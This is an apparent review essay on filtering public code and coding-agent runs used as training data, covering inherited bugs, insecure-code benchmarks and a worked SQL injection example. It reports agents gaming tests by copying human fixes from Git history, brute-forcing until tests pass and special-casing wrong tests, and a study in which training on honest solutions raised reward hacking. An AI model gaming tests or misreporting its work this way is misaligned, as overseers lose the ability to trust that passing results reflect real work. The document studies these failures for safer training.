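### Filters on public code

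The review *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) lists compilers, tests, style checkers and security analyzers among the tools that remove defective samples. Files of human-written code don't record how the programmer worked, so a process filter has to judge that from the finished code, for example by whether the code checks its inputs. An outcome filter uses what happened when someone ran the code or submitted it to a project.

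| Filter | What it checks | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Whether the code gives the expected outputs | Result |
| Merged change | Whether a project's maintainers accepted the code | Result, though it may reflect a reading of the code |
| Popularity | How many people starred or copied the project | Result, for the whole project |
| Static analysis | Whether the code contains known bad patterns, without running it | Conduct |
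| Review by a model | Whatever the instructions ask for | Usually conduct |

Popularity is the crudest of these filters because it gives every file in a project the same rating. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, cite evidence that filtering by popularity appears ineffective. Engineers who use only static analysis may keep useless code, because a function that does nothing has no security flaws. The review describes a reinforcement learning system in which rewarding only code quality produced trivial programs that didn't work. Rewarding passed tests as well reduced the problem.

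### Buggy prompts and one-statement bugs

OpenAI noticed that Codex, a model it fine-tuned on GitHub code, copied bugs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test in which researchers wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 programming problems, using common mistakes such as a loop that stops one item too early. Before each new problem, they showed Codex three solved problems with either correct or buggy solutions. Codex wrote worse code after seeing the buggy solutions, and telling it to write correct code helped only a little.

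Larger Codex models wrote more correct code overall, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, but bugs in the prompt reduced their accuracy more. The paper attributes this to the training data, where buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts the data well will add more bugs when it continues buggy code. The prompts might instead have confused Codex because they were unfamiliar, but OpenAI's researchers thought this unlikely, since GitHub has plenty of poor code.

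In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues tested whether Codex would repeat specific human mistakes. They collected 16,899 Java bugs that programmers had later fixed by changing one statement, such as a call to the wrong method. They gave Codex the code leading up to each bug and checked whether it wrote the bug or the fix. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), Guo, Ye and colleagues ran a similar test on later models with 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard bug collection.

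| Model | Bugs tested | Wrote the old bug | Wrote the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, largest version | 16,899 | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 546 | 16.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4 | 546 | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 27.8% | 27.7% |

These figures don't measure how often the models write bugs in ordinary work, because both tests used only places where a person had already made a mistake. The tests also used different sets of bugs, so the table can't show that GPT-4o improved on Codex. The models probably copied some of the bugs from files they had memorized, since 83% of the GPT-4o completions that resembled the old bug more than the fix matched the bug exactly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may behave differently.

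The bugs that Codex repeated had also been hard for people to find. Programmers had taken a median of 265 commits (saved changes to a project) to fix them, compared with 106 for the bugs where Codex wrote the fix. These bugs may be hard for both people and models to recognize. A bug that survives longer also has more time to spread into other projects, and from there into training data.

Codex could often write the correct line when given a comment describing the code. When Jesse and colleagues inserted machine-written comments describing the corrected code, fixes rose from 2,267 to 5,149. Bugs also rose, from 4,452 to 5,329, because Codex gave fewer answers that matched neither the buggy nor the corrected code. Even comments describing the buggy code raised fixes to 3,880.

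### Insecure code, from Copilot to current models

Codex also learned to write insecure code. When OpenAI's researchers prompted it to set up encryption, its code often used keys that were too short or a method that experts advise against, and larger versions weren't clearly better. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites early studies in which about 40% of programs from GitHub's Copilot were vulnerable, and only 5 of 21 programs by ChatGPT were secure without further prompting. The paper adds that programmers merge ChatGPT's code into open-source projects, where later models can learn from it.

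To see whether newer models write more secure code, Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven developers on 119 short tasks in five programming languages. The prompts didn't mention security. The researchers ran each program through ordinary tests, then gave it an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. About 30% of GPT-4o's attempts worked but were insecure. That share fell to about 10% with GPT-5, then rose to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026.

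Google's flagship models seem to have improved less. About 31% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's attempts produced working but insecure code, compared with 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But the newer model wrote working code in 94% of attempts instead of 69%, so the insecure share of working programs fell from roughly 44% to 30%. All seven developers' newest models wrote secure, working code more often than their first ones, though progress varied by type of weakness.

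| Weakness | What an attacker can do | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Request forgery | Make a server contact an address the attacker chose | Less common for every developer |
| Cross-site scripting | Put a script into a web page that others will open | Gone from OpenAI's flagship, still at the maximum in Qwen models |
| Log injection | Add false entries to a program's records | Still near the maximum almost everywhere |
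| Resource exhaustion | Tie up a computer with a specially built input | More common in flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek |

Log injection looks like an inherited mistake, because models from different developers all fail to remove line breaks from a message before logging it. Resource exhaustion may have another cause. Earlier models wrote code that searched for the user's text literally, while the newest models write code that treats it as a search pattern. This is more flexible, but it lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes very long to match.

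The programming language can matter more than the model. When the task was to check a digital signature, 73% of the working Go solutions were insecure, compared with 4% of the working Python solutions. The Python library cannot check a signature unless the programmer names the allowed method, so nearly every Python program names one. An outcome filter can also reject code that omits the method, because that code fails when run.

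Larger tasks give worse results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, and the best agent wrote working, secure code on only 25% of them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) tested the strongest models of October 2026 on another set, SusVibes. Each model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the ordinary tests than on the security tests. These benchmarks count flaws without tracing them to the training data, so they can't show how many the models inherited.

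### A flaw that passes every test

Suppose a programmer writes a function that checks whether a username exists in a database. It builds the database command by pasting the name into a piece of text:

```python
query = "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

The tests look up "maria", who has an account, and "zoe", who doesn't, and the function returns the right result for both. But if a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1` as a name, the quotation mark after the x ends the name early, and the database runs the rest as part of the command. Because 1 always equals 1, every row matches, and the function reports that the user exists. This is an injection flaw, and on a login form a similar trick can let someone in without a password. The safe version uses `WHERE name = ?` and sends the name separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

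An outcome filter based on these tests keeps both versions. A security analyzer can flag the version that pastes text into a database command without running the code, because this is a known bad pattern. A reviewer who knows the pattern will also reject it, but one who has always written database commands this way may not.

Analyzers also miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a study of Copilot's code in which the analyzer CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%.

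Testing with the surname O'Brien would also have caught the flaw, because the apostrophe would have ended the name early and caused an error. How much an outcome filter catches therefore depends partly on what the tester knows about good conduct.

### When someone reads the outcome

The same function can pass an outcome filter one year and fail it the next. For example, a login function might pass its tests and be merged, then fail a year later for a user named O'Brien because the apostrophe breaks its SQL query. Another programmer then repairs it in a commit labeled "fix SQL injection". An engineer who collected the code before the repair would count it as a success. Checking the code's later history is also outcome filtering, but over a longer period, and it would count the original function as a failure.

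Jahanshahi and Mockus applied this idea to the Stack v2, a public training set with almost 583 million distinct file versions. They traced those versions through nearly all public projects and found that 17% had a newer version, and that in 17% of those cases the newer version fixed a bug. That is about 3% of the whole set, or some 17 million file versions. They identified fixes by words such as "bug" or "error" in the commit message, and three of the 20 commits they checked by hand weren't clearly fixes.

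Even a smaller, cleaned version of the Stack v2 contained 19,944 files that programmers had later repaired because of a publicly catalogued vulnerability. The dataset's makers could have used many of the repaired versions, because they released it in 2024 and half of the updates to its files dated from June 2020 or earlier.

A file with no later fix may still have bugs. About 58% of the file versions in the Stack v2 were originals that nobody had changed, and Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that many of them got little use. Heavily used code tends to collect more fixes because more people run into its bugs. A filter that dropped every file with a later fix could therefore favor neglected code over code that many people had tested. Jahanshahi and Mockus recommend replacing old versions with repaired ones and giving priority to code that people have revised. They didn't train a model on the resulting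 data, so the effect is unknown.

*PROBE* (2026) reports that frontier coding agents find different bugs from the ones that maintainers fix. Engineers who can use both model review and maintainers' fixes to check code would probably catch more bugs.

### What security filtering does to a model

The best evidence that filtering training code changes what a model writes comes from *Quality In, Quality Out*, by Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned one copy of a small DeepSeek model on 4.4 million Python functions from public projects, and another on the same data without the functions that the analyzer Semgrep flagged. This removed 5.0% of the functions for security or quality problems and 0.8% for invalid syntax. Each model wrote 551,641 functions from short descriptions.

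| | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a flagged problem | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with invalid syntax | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| Total flagged problems | 73,251 | 22,466 |
| Flagged security problems | about 5,030 | about 2,760 |
| HumanEval problems solved | 51% | 50% |

Removing about 6% of the data cut the share of flagged functions by almost two thirds, with no clear loss in correctness. Security problems fell by 45%, compared with 69% for flagged problems overall. Some flaws may have survived because the model had already learned from two trillion tokens, mostly code, before either round of fine-tuning.

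Semgrep also graded the results, which probably makes the filter look more effective than it is. A model can learn to avoid the patterns Semgrep detects and still write flaws that Semgrep misses. Improta and colleagues checked 400 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and found 98% correct, but that check doesn't measure how many flaws Semgrep missed.

Semgrep also doesn't account for what the code is used for. One task was to hash a vehicle's listing number. The unfiltered model used MD5, an old hash function that is unsafe for digital signatures, while the filtered model used the stronger SHA-256. Both versions worked, and MD5 may have been harmless for car listings.

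The model also made mistakes that human programmers rarely make. It often wrote "if" statements whose two branches did the same thing.

Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a smaller experiment that also included the username function. The model trained on unfiltered code pasted the name into the database command, while the one trained on filtered code used question marks as placeholders. This is little more than an anecdote, because neither function ran without corrections and nearly everything the two models wrote for the other prompts was wrong.

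### Whether models need to see bugs

One objection to filtering is that a model that never sees bugs may not recognize them. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gives this some support. When models had to finish programs whose existing code contained a potential bug, their success rate fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3.1%, lower than when they started from scratch. In about 90% of cases, their usual completions were the same with or without the bug. The paper suggests that models also have trouble working around such bugs because the patterns are rare in high-quality code.

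But models of that period learned from public code that was full of bugs, so seeing bugs evidently wasn't enough to learn to recognize them. Ordinary code gives little help with this, because the lines after an unnoticed bug continue as though nothing were wrong.

The Codex paper suggests labeling training code by quality and then prompting the model for high-quality code, much as Mathieu and colleagues gave their StarCraft network each player's rating. The model would still see bad code but would learn to associate it with a different label. This depends on accurate labels, since code with a flaw that the analyzer misses would be labeled high-quality.

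Loss masking is another way to keep the flawed database command in the training text without training the model to write it. But if the rest of the file is unchanged, the model still learns to continue past an injection flaw without reacting to it. Bug-fix commits are better training text, because engineers could mask the loss on the flawed version and train the model to write the repaired one. They would also need to include sound code that needs no change, or the model might learn to find fault with everything it reads.

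## Filtering the runs that coding agents learn from

A coding agent's run records every file the agent opened, every command it gave and every error message it received, so it shows far more about how the work was done than a finished program does. Developers who train new agents on such runs can filter them by process as well as by outcome, but many filter by outcome alone and keep whatever passed the tests. Two papers from 2026 report results that seem to conflict on how much filtering matters. In one, a model learned about as well from unchecked runs as from checked ones. In the other, models learned more from a carefully chosen tenth of the passing runs than from all of them.

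### The standard recipe

Developers usually have a strong model, the teacher, attempt thousands of programming tasks, then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the runs that pass the tests. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline. Each task consists of an issue (a bug report or feature request), a copy of the software project, and a set of tests. Two teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempted each issue between 3 and 12 times. The team dropped every run whose patch (the lines it added and deleted) failed a test. It also dropped runs with malformed commands, as well as the longest 5% or so of the passing runs, which risked exhausting the computers' memory.

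Finally, the team removed issues that the teachers always solved or always failed. Issues that the teachers always failed had no passing runs, so in effect this step removed only the easy issues. Removing them raised the student's score from 54.2% to 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects. Before training, the student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had scored 6.2%.

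The demonstrators here are models. People wrote the software and many of the issues, but the student model copies the teacher model's behavior, such as which file it opens first and what it does after an error.

The student also trains on only part of the record. Song and colleagues masked the loss on command output, so the student learns to write the command that runs the tests but not to predict what the tests will print.

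### Passing runs with flawed conduct

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) measured how often poor work passes the tests. They collected 1,136 passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks by agents built on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each task, they merged several passing runs into a map of known ways to solve it. They then compared each run with a map built from other runs, scoring how much of the map it covered and whether it moved in a sensible order from exploring to editing to checking. They rated 20.2% of the runs ideal, 69.1% solid and 10.7% (122 runs) lucky.

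| Kind of lucky pass | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Repeated similar attempts until one passed |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | Repaired part of the problem, and the tests didn't cover the rest |
| Short and unchecked | 19 | Made an edit and submitted it without testing |
| Unusual but valid | 15 | Took a route that few other runs took |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Searched for a long time without focus |

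The agent did nothing wrong in the 15 unusual runs, and excluding them lowers the share to 9.4%. The incomplete fixes are failures that the tests missed, so better tests would remove them without anyone judging the agent's conduct. In the remaining 66 runs, about 6% of all passing runs, the main fault was the way the agent worked. The total also depends on the researchers' cutoff score. They chose the score that best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot study, which may not be the score at which a run becomes a bad example.

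The share of passing runs that were lucky varied widely by teacher. It was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Even a teacher with a high pass rate could have many lucky passes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 77.3% of the time, but 18.7% of its passes were lucky, many of them short and unchecked. A developer who filters by tests alone would therefore get much cleaner data from some teachers than from others. This method can't find a mistake that all the teachers make, because any habit that most passing runs share counts as normal in a map made from them.

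### Reading the fix from the version history

A coding agent can cheat by copying an existing fix and still produce correct code. Most software projects use Git, a program that stores past versions of the code along with a message about each change. Many training tasks come from issues that people fixed long ago, so the agent's copy of the project may include the fix. The agent can list the changes with `git log`, find one whose message matches the issue, display it with `git show`, and copy it. The tests then pass because the code is correct, and no test of the code can show where the agent got it.

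Because this cheat nearly always works, repeated rounds of filtering by tests would make it more common, as in the earlier illustration. Song and colleagues blocked both commands while the teachers worked, so an agent that tried one received a warning. When they lifted the ban at test time, they found 51 attempts by the fine-tuned student to look up a fix. The student solved 56.8% of the tasks involved, about its usual rate, and its overall score fell from 57.8% to 57.0%. They suggest that the student cheated badly because it had never seen the cheat work. The student still tried to cheat, but keeping successful cheats out of the demonstrations seems to have kept it from learning how to do so effectively.

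Blocking commands has drawbacks. Other Git commands, such as `git diff`, can reveal old code, and programmers have honest reasons to read a file's history, such as finding out when a bug appeared. A blocked attempt can also remain in a run that later passes, and unless someone masks it, the student learns to make the attempt.

Zheng and colleagues instead check the record of each run afterwards for Git commands that revealed part of the human fix before the agent edited any code. This check doesn't flag honest uses of the history. They cite Song's team and *SWE-Lego* (2026), which fine-tunes models on 18,000 checked runs, for the concern that such shortcuts teach models to cheat. The simplest protection is probably to delete all later versions of the code from the project before the agent starts.

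### SERA: training without tests

Many projects have too few tests for the standard recipe. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for tests by having a teacher model make the same change twice. The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air in most of the experiments.

1. The teacher receives a randomly chosen function and a vague statement that it has a certain kind of bug, from a list of 51 kinds. It explores the project and changes something.
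2. The teacher writes a description of the change, in the style of a request to a software project.
3. Starting again with only that description, the teacher tries to reproduce the change.
4. A program compares the two patches line by line.

If P₁ is the set of lines changed in the first patch and P₂ the set changed in the second, the comparison gives the line recall:

r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|.

If the first patch changes ten lines and the second contains six of them, r is 0.6. Extra lines in the second patch don't lower r.

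Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a student model, Qwen 3-32B, on second attempts selected at four thresholds of r, from 0 to 1. With up to 7,400 runs, scores on SWE-bench Verified were similar at every threshold, with no significant difference (Kruskal-Wallis, H(3) = 7.19, p = .066). Runs from the first attempt, which had no earlier patch to match, worked about as well. They conclude that strict checking is unnecessary at this scale, because even a run with a wrong patch can show how to turn a request into an edit.

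That conclusion needs caution, because r measures agreement with another patch by the same model, and nobody tested either patch. Suppose a function crashes on an empty list. One patch might add a check at the top of the function and the other might rewrite the loop. Both would work, but r would be zero. Two identical patches could also both be wrong. Shen and colleagues found that line recall correlated closely with the share of issues solved across 1,036 evaluations on SWE-bench Verified. But each evaluation averages over hundreds of tasks, so the correlation is much weaker evidence about whether a particular patch works.

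The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the thresholds are equally good. The test appears to have compared only 12 scores, three for each threshold. The reported effect size of 0.52 means the threshold accounted for roughly half the variation in the scores' ranks. A real difference could easily produce this result in such a small experiment. That difference might not favor strict matching, though, since Shen and colleagues judged the unverified runs at least as good as the verified ones. The lowest threshold may also have admitted runs with any value of r, in which case the "unverified" set included many runs that matched well.

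The teacher's written reasoning mattered far more. The student scored 41% after training on 4,200 complete runs. When Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept only the commands, it scored 23%, no better than its 24.4% before training. They trained on the stripped runs only once, but the drop is much too large to be noise. A recording of a human programmer's commands would resemble the stripped runs, which may be one reason developers prefer model demonstrators.

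### SWE-Prime: choosing among passing runs

Zheng and colleagues first followed the standard recipe, keeping only the 32,161 runs that had solved their issues from a public set of 67,074 by Qwen3-Coder-480B. They then averaged five scores for each remaining run, four for conduct and one for the scope of the patch.

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Workflow | 1 if the agent inspected the project before its first edit and ran a check after its last, otherwise 0 |
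| Tool use | The run's percentile rank for the share of its tool calls that worked |
| Repetition | 0 if the agent ever made the same call twice in a row, otherwise 1 |
| Version history | 0 if a Git command revealed the human fix before the agent edited anything, otherwise 1 |
| Patch scope | Files in the human fix divided by files in the agent's patch, times the same ratio for lines, with each ratio capped at 1 |

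If a person fixed the issue by changing 10 lines in one file and the agent changed 20 lines in two files, the patch scope is ½ × ½ = 0.25. The human fix is therefore the standard, even though a model made the demonstrations. If the human developer hid a symptom with one line, an agent that repaired the cause with five lines would lose points.

Because the five signals count equally, looking up the fix lowers a run's score no more than repeating a single command does. A run in which the agent cheated but did everything else perfectly would score 0.8, well above many honest runs. Discarding runs with cheating would be safer.

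Next, Zheng and colleagues group similar issues and take the highest-scoring runs from each group until they have a tenth of the total. Another model divides these runs into segments and rates each from 0 to 10. The rating depends on whether the segment contributed to the fix, whether it responds clearly to evidence the agent had at the time, and whether it contains risky behavior. The researchers mask every segment rated below 7.

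The table shows the percentage of issues that three students solved on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 tasks in four programming languages.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | All passing runs | Random tenth | Tenth chosen by whole-run score | Same tenth, with segments masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Verified | 25.2 | 36.8 | 26.6 | 34.6 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, Pro | 8.2 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 17.1 | 18.9 |
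| GLM-4.7-Flash, Verified | 40.4 | 41.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 51.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Pro | 11.2 | 24.6 | 10.8 | 23.0 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Verified | 44.8 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 50.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Pro | 29.6 | 31.1 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 34.8 |

Choosing whole runs by score worked much better than choosing them at random. It roughly matched training on all the passing runs, doing slightly better in two comparisons and slightly worse in four. Part of its advantage over random choice may come from the grouping, which spreads the selection across different kinds of issue. Only the full method, which also masks segments, beat training on all the passing runs in all six comparisons.

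Some of those margins are small. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder's gain over training on all the runs is 2.2 points, or 11 tasks. Shen and colleagues found that repeated evaluations of coding agents had standard deviations of 0.5 to 3 points. Zheng and colleagues report one score per student, without an error range. The consistent gains across three students are more convincing than any single margin.

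The way they chose the settings is a bigger concern. They picked both the one-tenth share and the cutoff of 7 by testing Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified, so its score there is partly the best of several tries. Of the four cutoffs with published scores, only 7 beat the 50.2% the model reached without masking. Cutoffs of 5, 8 and 9 gave 46.8%, 49.6% and 47.0%. They didn't use SWE-Bench Pro to choose the settings, and the method still beat training on all the runs there by 2 to 4 points, so I think the gain is probably real but may depend on careful tuning.

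The model that rates the segments also sees the human fix, which can cause outcome bias. An agent might sensibly check the most likely cause of a bug, rule it out and move on. The model may rate that search as irrelevant because it has seen where the bug was. Zheng and colleagues instruct the model to consider what the agent knew at the time, but that may not remove the bias, as in the surgery experiment.

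The students picked up the behavior that the filter selected for. Compared with students trained on all passing runs, they repeated fewer useless actions and more often inspected the project before editing. They also solved more issues and took 4 to 13 fewer turns on average. These measures overlap with the filter's own signals, so they show that the students learned the behavior, but not that it caused their higher scores.

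### How far the two results conflict

Shen and colleagues varied a rough measure of the result but not conduct, while Zheng and colleagues varied conduct among runs that had all passed. Both could be right if a student learns mainly from the steps in a run and much less from whether the final patch works. The large loss from deleting the reasoning fits this explanation, as does the finding that models learned mathematics from reasoning traces with wrong answers.

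The two studies' results for whole runs are also closer than they first appear. Shen and colleagues tried two simple filters on their first-attempt runs, one dropping runs with patches longer than 40 lines and the other dropping runs whose command outputs averaged more than 600 tokens. The student scored 43.7% with the first filter, 44.0% with the second and 43.9% with neither. In Zheng's experiments, too, choosing whole runs by conduct used much less data but rarely improved on using everything. Zheng's consistent gains came from masking parts of runs, which Shen and colleagues didn't try.

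The student's starting ability may explain some of the remaining difference. Training on a random tenth of the passing runs raised the weakest of Zheng's students by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, but lowered the middle one by 0.8 and the strongest by 3.6. The order was the same on SWE-Bench Pro. A weak student can learn from almost any competent run, while a stronger one may pick up habits worse than its own. Three students are too few to establish this, but Shen and colleagues, whose own student started at only 24.4%, likewise expect that checking may become necessary once a model has learned what it can from unchecked runs.

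Neither experiment shows whether filtering by tests is worthwhile. Shen and colleagues never ran tests on the patches, and Zheng and colleagues excluded the 34,913 runs without a recorded success before they began. Researchers could settle much of the question with the same public data by scoring the conduct of all 67,074 runs, then training students on equal numbers of runs from each combination of result (pass or fail) and conduct (good or bad). They would have to score conduct without using the result or the human fix, because otherwise the score would partly measure the outcome.

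### Lost recoveries

Failed runs contain experience that successful ones often lack. In their survey *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list failed installations, conflicting software versions, unsuccessful repairs and decisions to undo a change. They warn that keeping only successful runs can remove the examples that would teach a model to diagnose problems and recover from them.

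Passing runs contain recoveries too, because an agent can make a mistake, correct it and still pass. But a filter on conduct can remove these runs as well. Zheng's tool-use signal ranks runs with more failed calls lower, so it favors runs without errors over runs in which the agent recovered from them. Zheng's segment judge gives credit for recovering from errors, but it is applied only to the runs kept by the first selection.

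Loss masking can teach the student how an agent recovered from a mistake without teaching the mistake itself. According to Zheng and colleagues, *SWE-Lego* masks steps in which a tool call failed. Suppose an agent tries to open a file under the wrong name, gets an error, lists the folder's contents and opens the right file. If the first call is masked, the student learns to list the folder after such an error, but doesn't learn to guess the name. But the rule has to distinguish mistaken commands from useful ones that report a problem. When an agent runs a test to reproduce a bug, the test is supposed to fail, and masking that step would keep the student from learning a good habit.

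Masking is harder to apply to runs that failed altogether. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks, with two people checking the labels for each run. In half of the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7. At about step 12, the median run passed the point after which it never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. Unlike the single slip near the end of the arithmetic trace, the decisive error in a failed run tends to come early and stay hidden, and many later steps look reasonable while building on it. A judge that reads one step at a time would miss much of this.

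*FailForge* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) uses failed runs to guide new attempts. The teacher model, Kimi-K2.6, attempted 2,401 tasks five times each and never solved 832 of them. The standard method would discard these tasks, the hardest in the set. For each one, the teacher studied the failed runs, the test results and the human fix, then wrote a short "skill", general advice such as checking every place that uses a name before changing it. A second model rejected skills from which a reader could reconstruct the fix. The teacher then tried each task five more times with the skill to read. The researchers took the first successful run for each task, deleted the skill from its text, and added the run to the training data.

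They compared this with making five more attempts without help, and with giving the teacher a hint about the specific bug. The table gives the students' first-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Treatment of the 832 unsolved tasks | Tasks recovered | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | 0 | 59.6% | 63.6% |
| Five more attempts | 119 | 63.0% | 66.4% |
| Five attempts with a hint | 352 | 63.8% | 65.2% |
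| Five attempts with a skill | 218 | 66.2% | 67.2% |

Hints recovered the most tasks, but the students learned less from hints than from skills. This fits the earlier finding that models learn badly from reasoning written toward a known answer. Another of Lv's tests also fits, since dropping the check for leaked fixes lowered the smaller student's score from 66.2% to 63.6%. The check caught only 78% of the leaks that human reviewers had identified in a sample.

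The evidence that hard tasks are worth recovering is better than the evidence for using skills to recover them. When Lv and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary runs with an equal number of recovered ones, the smaller student's score rose from 59.6% to 63.8%, so more data alone doesn't explain the gain. But skills beat five unaided attempts by only 0.8 points for the larger student, and on a benchmark covering several programming languages, the two methods tied on first attempts for both students.

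This method adds only successful runs. The failed runs shape the advice but never enter the training data. The student trains on solutions to harder problems, but its data includes a recovery only when the teacher made a mistake during a guided attempt and then corrected it.

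## Reward hacking learned from honest answers

Demonstrations can teach a model to cheat even after an engineer has removed every cheat from them. In 2025, three researchers showed this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that hacked tests more often after training on honest solutions it had written itself. The filter checked only the final code and left in the reasoning that came before it. Similarly, a test wouldn't reveal that an agent had copied a correct fix from the version history.

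### Honest solutions to problems with a wrong test

Each problem described a short Python function to write and listed several tests, one of them wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test listed 20 as the expected output for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct function returns 0 and fails that test. To pass, the model has to special-case, which means writing code that returns the expected output for those particular inputs. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it special-cased at least one test.

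A filter that kept whatever passed the tests would have kept the hacks and dropped the honest solutions. The researchers selected for honest code instead:

1. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the problem) that told it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and said it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions were hacks.
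2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, used a model judge to identify hacks, and selected honest solutions.
3. They inspected the selected solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The dataset had only 146 examples.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, including the reasoning, but deleted the system prompt that had encouraged special-casing.

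On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training data, hacking fell. The training data included the honest code both with and without the prompt, so the increase came from removing the prompt.

Training on hacks with the prompt removed raised the hacking rate most. The researchers also report that training on honest solutions with the prompt removed led to nearly as much hacking as training on hacks with the prompt kept. This similarity is less striking because a model trained on hacks with the prompt in place may learn to hack mainly when a prompt asks for it.

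The model often reasoned about the tests even when it wrote honest code. It mentioned the tests in half of the traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and identified a test as wrong in 20%. In the problem about the smallest number, it noticed the incorrect test, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote a correct function. In another problem, it planned to return the first of three numbers in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but its code correctly returned the largest. Most traces looked more innocent than these. Of ten chosen at random, the researchers judged only two suspicious and one borderline.

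### Why the same data raised hacking in some models and lowered it in others

A model that copied the honest examples perfectly would never hack, so the increase in hacking depends on imperfect learning. The trained model may have more readily learned to think about special-casing than to decide against it.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model hacks half the time when it considers special-casing in its reasoning, and 2% of the time otherwise. Under the encouraging prompt, it considers special-casing in half of its traces, so it hacks in 26% of attempts. After the filter removes the hacks, the model still considers special-casing in 34% of the remaining traces. Now suppose training leads a model to consider special-casing in 34% of its attempts but doesn't change how often it hacks when it does.

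| | Traces that consider special-casing | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely considers it, before training | 10% | 7% |
| Model that usually considers it, before training | 90% | 45% |
| Either model, after training | 34% | 18% |

The same honest examples raise hacking in the first model and lower it in the second. Similarly, when the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training with it.

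The calculation leaves out anything a model learns from the honest endings, which would lower both final rates. With more examples or longer training, this effect might become large enough to reduce hacking below its starting rate.

The filter could also have skewed which problems stayed in the data. If it had dropped every problem where the model usually hacked, then in many of the remaining traces the model would have considered special-casing on problems where it was hard to do. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this bias, because a problem stays in the data if even one of the ten is honest.

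### Copied reasoning or hidden traces of the prompt

The researchers consider two explanations. The model may have copied reasoning about passing tests, which a person could find by reading the traces. Or the prompt may have left statistical patterns in the model's word choices that no reader would notice but that passed on the tendency to hack.

They tried to separate the two by training other models on the data, assuming that hidden patterns would affect only the model that had produced them. The data increased hacking in those models too, relative to training with the prompt, so they concluded that hidden patterns couldn't be the whole explanation. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, where hidden patterns may have added to it. Later experiments, described below, weaken the assumption by showing that hidden patterns sometimes affect unrelated models too, though usually much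 less.

A more direct test would train one model on the code alone and another on the code with its reasoning. If hacking rose only with the reasoning, that would suggest the reasoning was the cause. If it rose with the code alone, something in the honest code would have to be causing it. The researchers agreed that this comparison would be valuable, as would rewriting the reasoning to remove any mention of tests. One of them predicted that halving the share of traces that mentioned tests would shrink the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models.

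Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) made the closest later comparison in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained models on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for wrong answers, and either kept or deleted the reasoning. Keeping the reasoning made the models less likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions when a later prompt resembled the training prompt. So reasoning can limit what a model learns from bad answers, perhaps because it makes clear that the model was following instructions. This is a different question from the one in the hacking experiment, which used good answers without such instructions.

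The researchers say the setup in their experiment almost certainly doesn't explain why frontier models hack, since developers don't normally produce data under a prompt that encourages hacking and then delete the prompt. Their broader concern is that if some other part of training makes a model think more about hacking, the model may hack more, however well its developers detect hacks.

### The same code with a different stated reason

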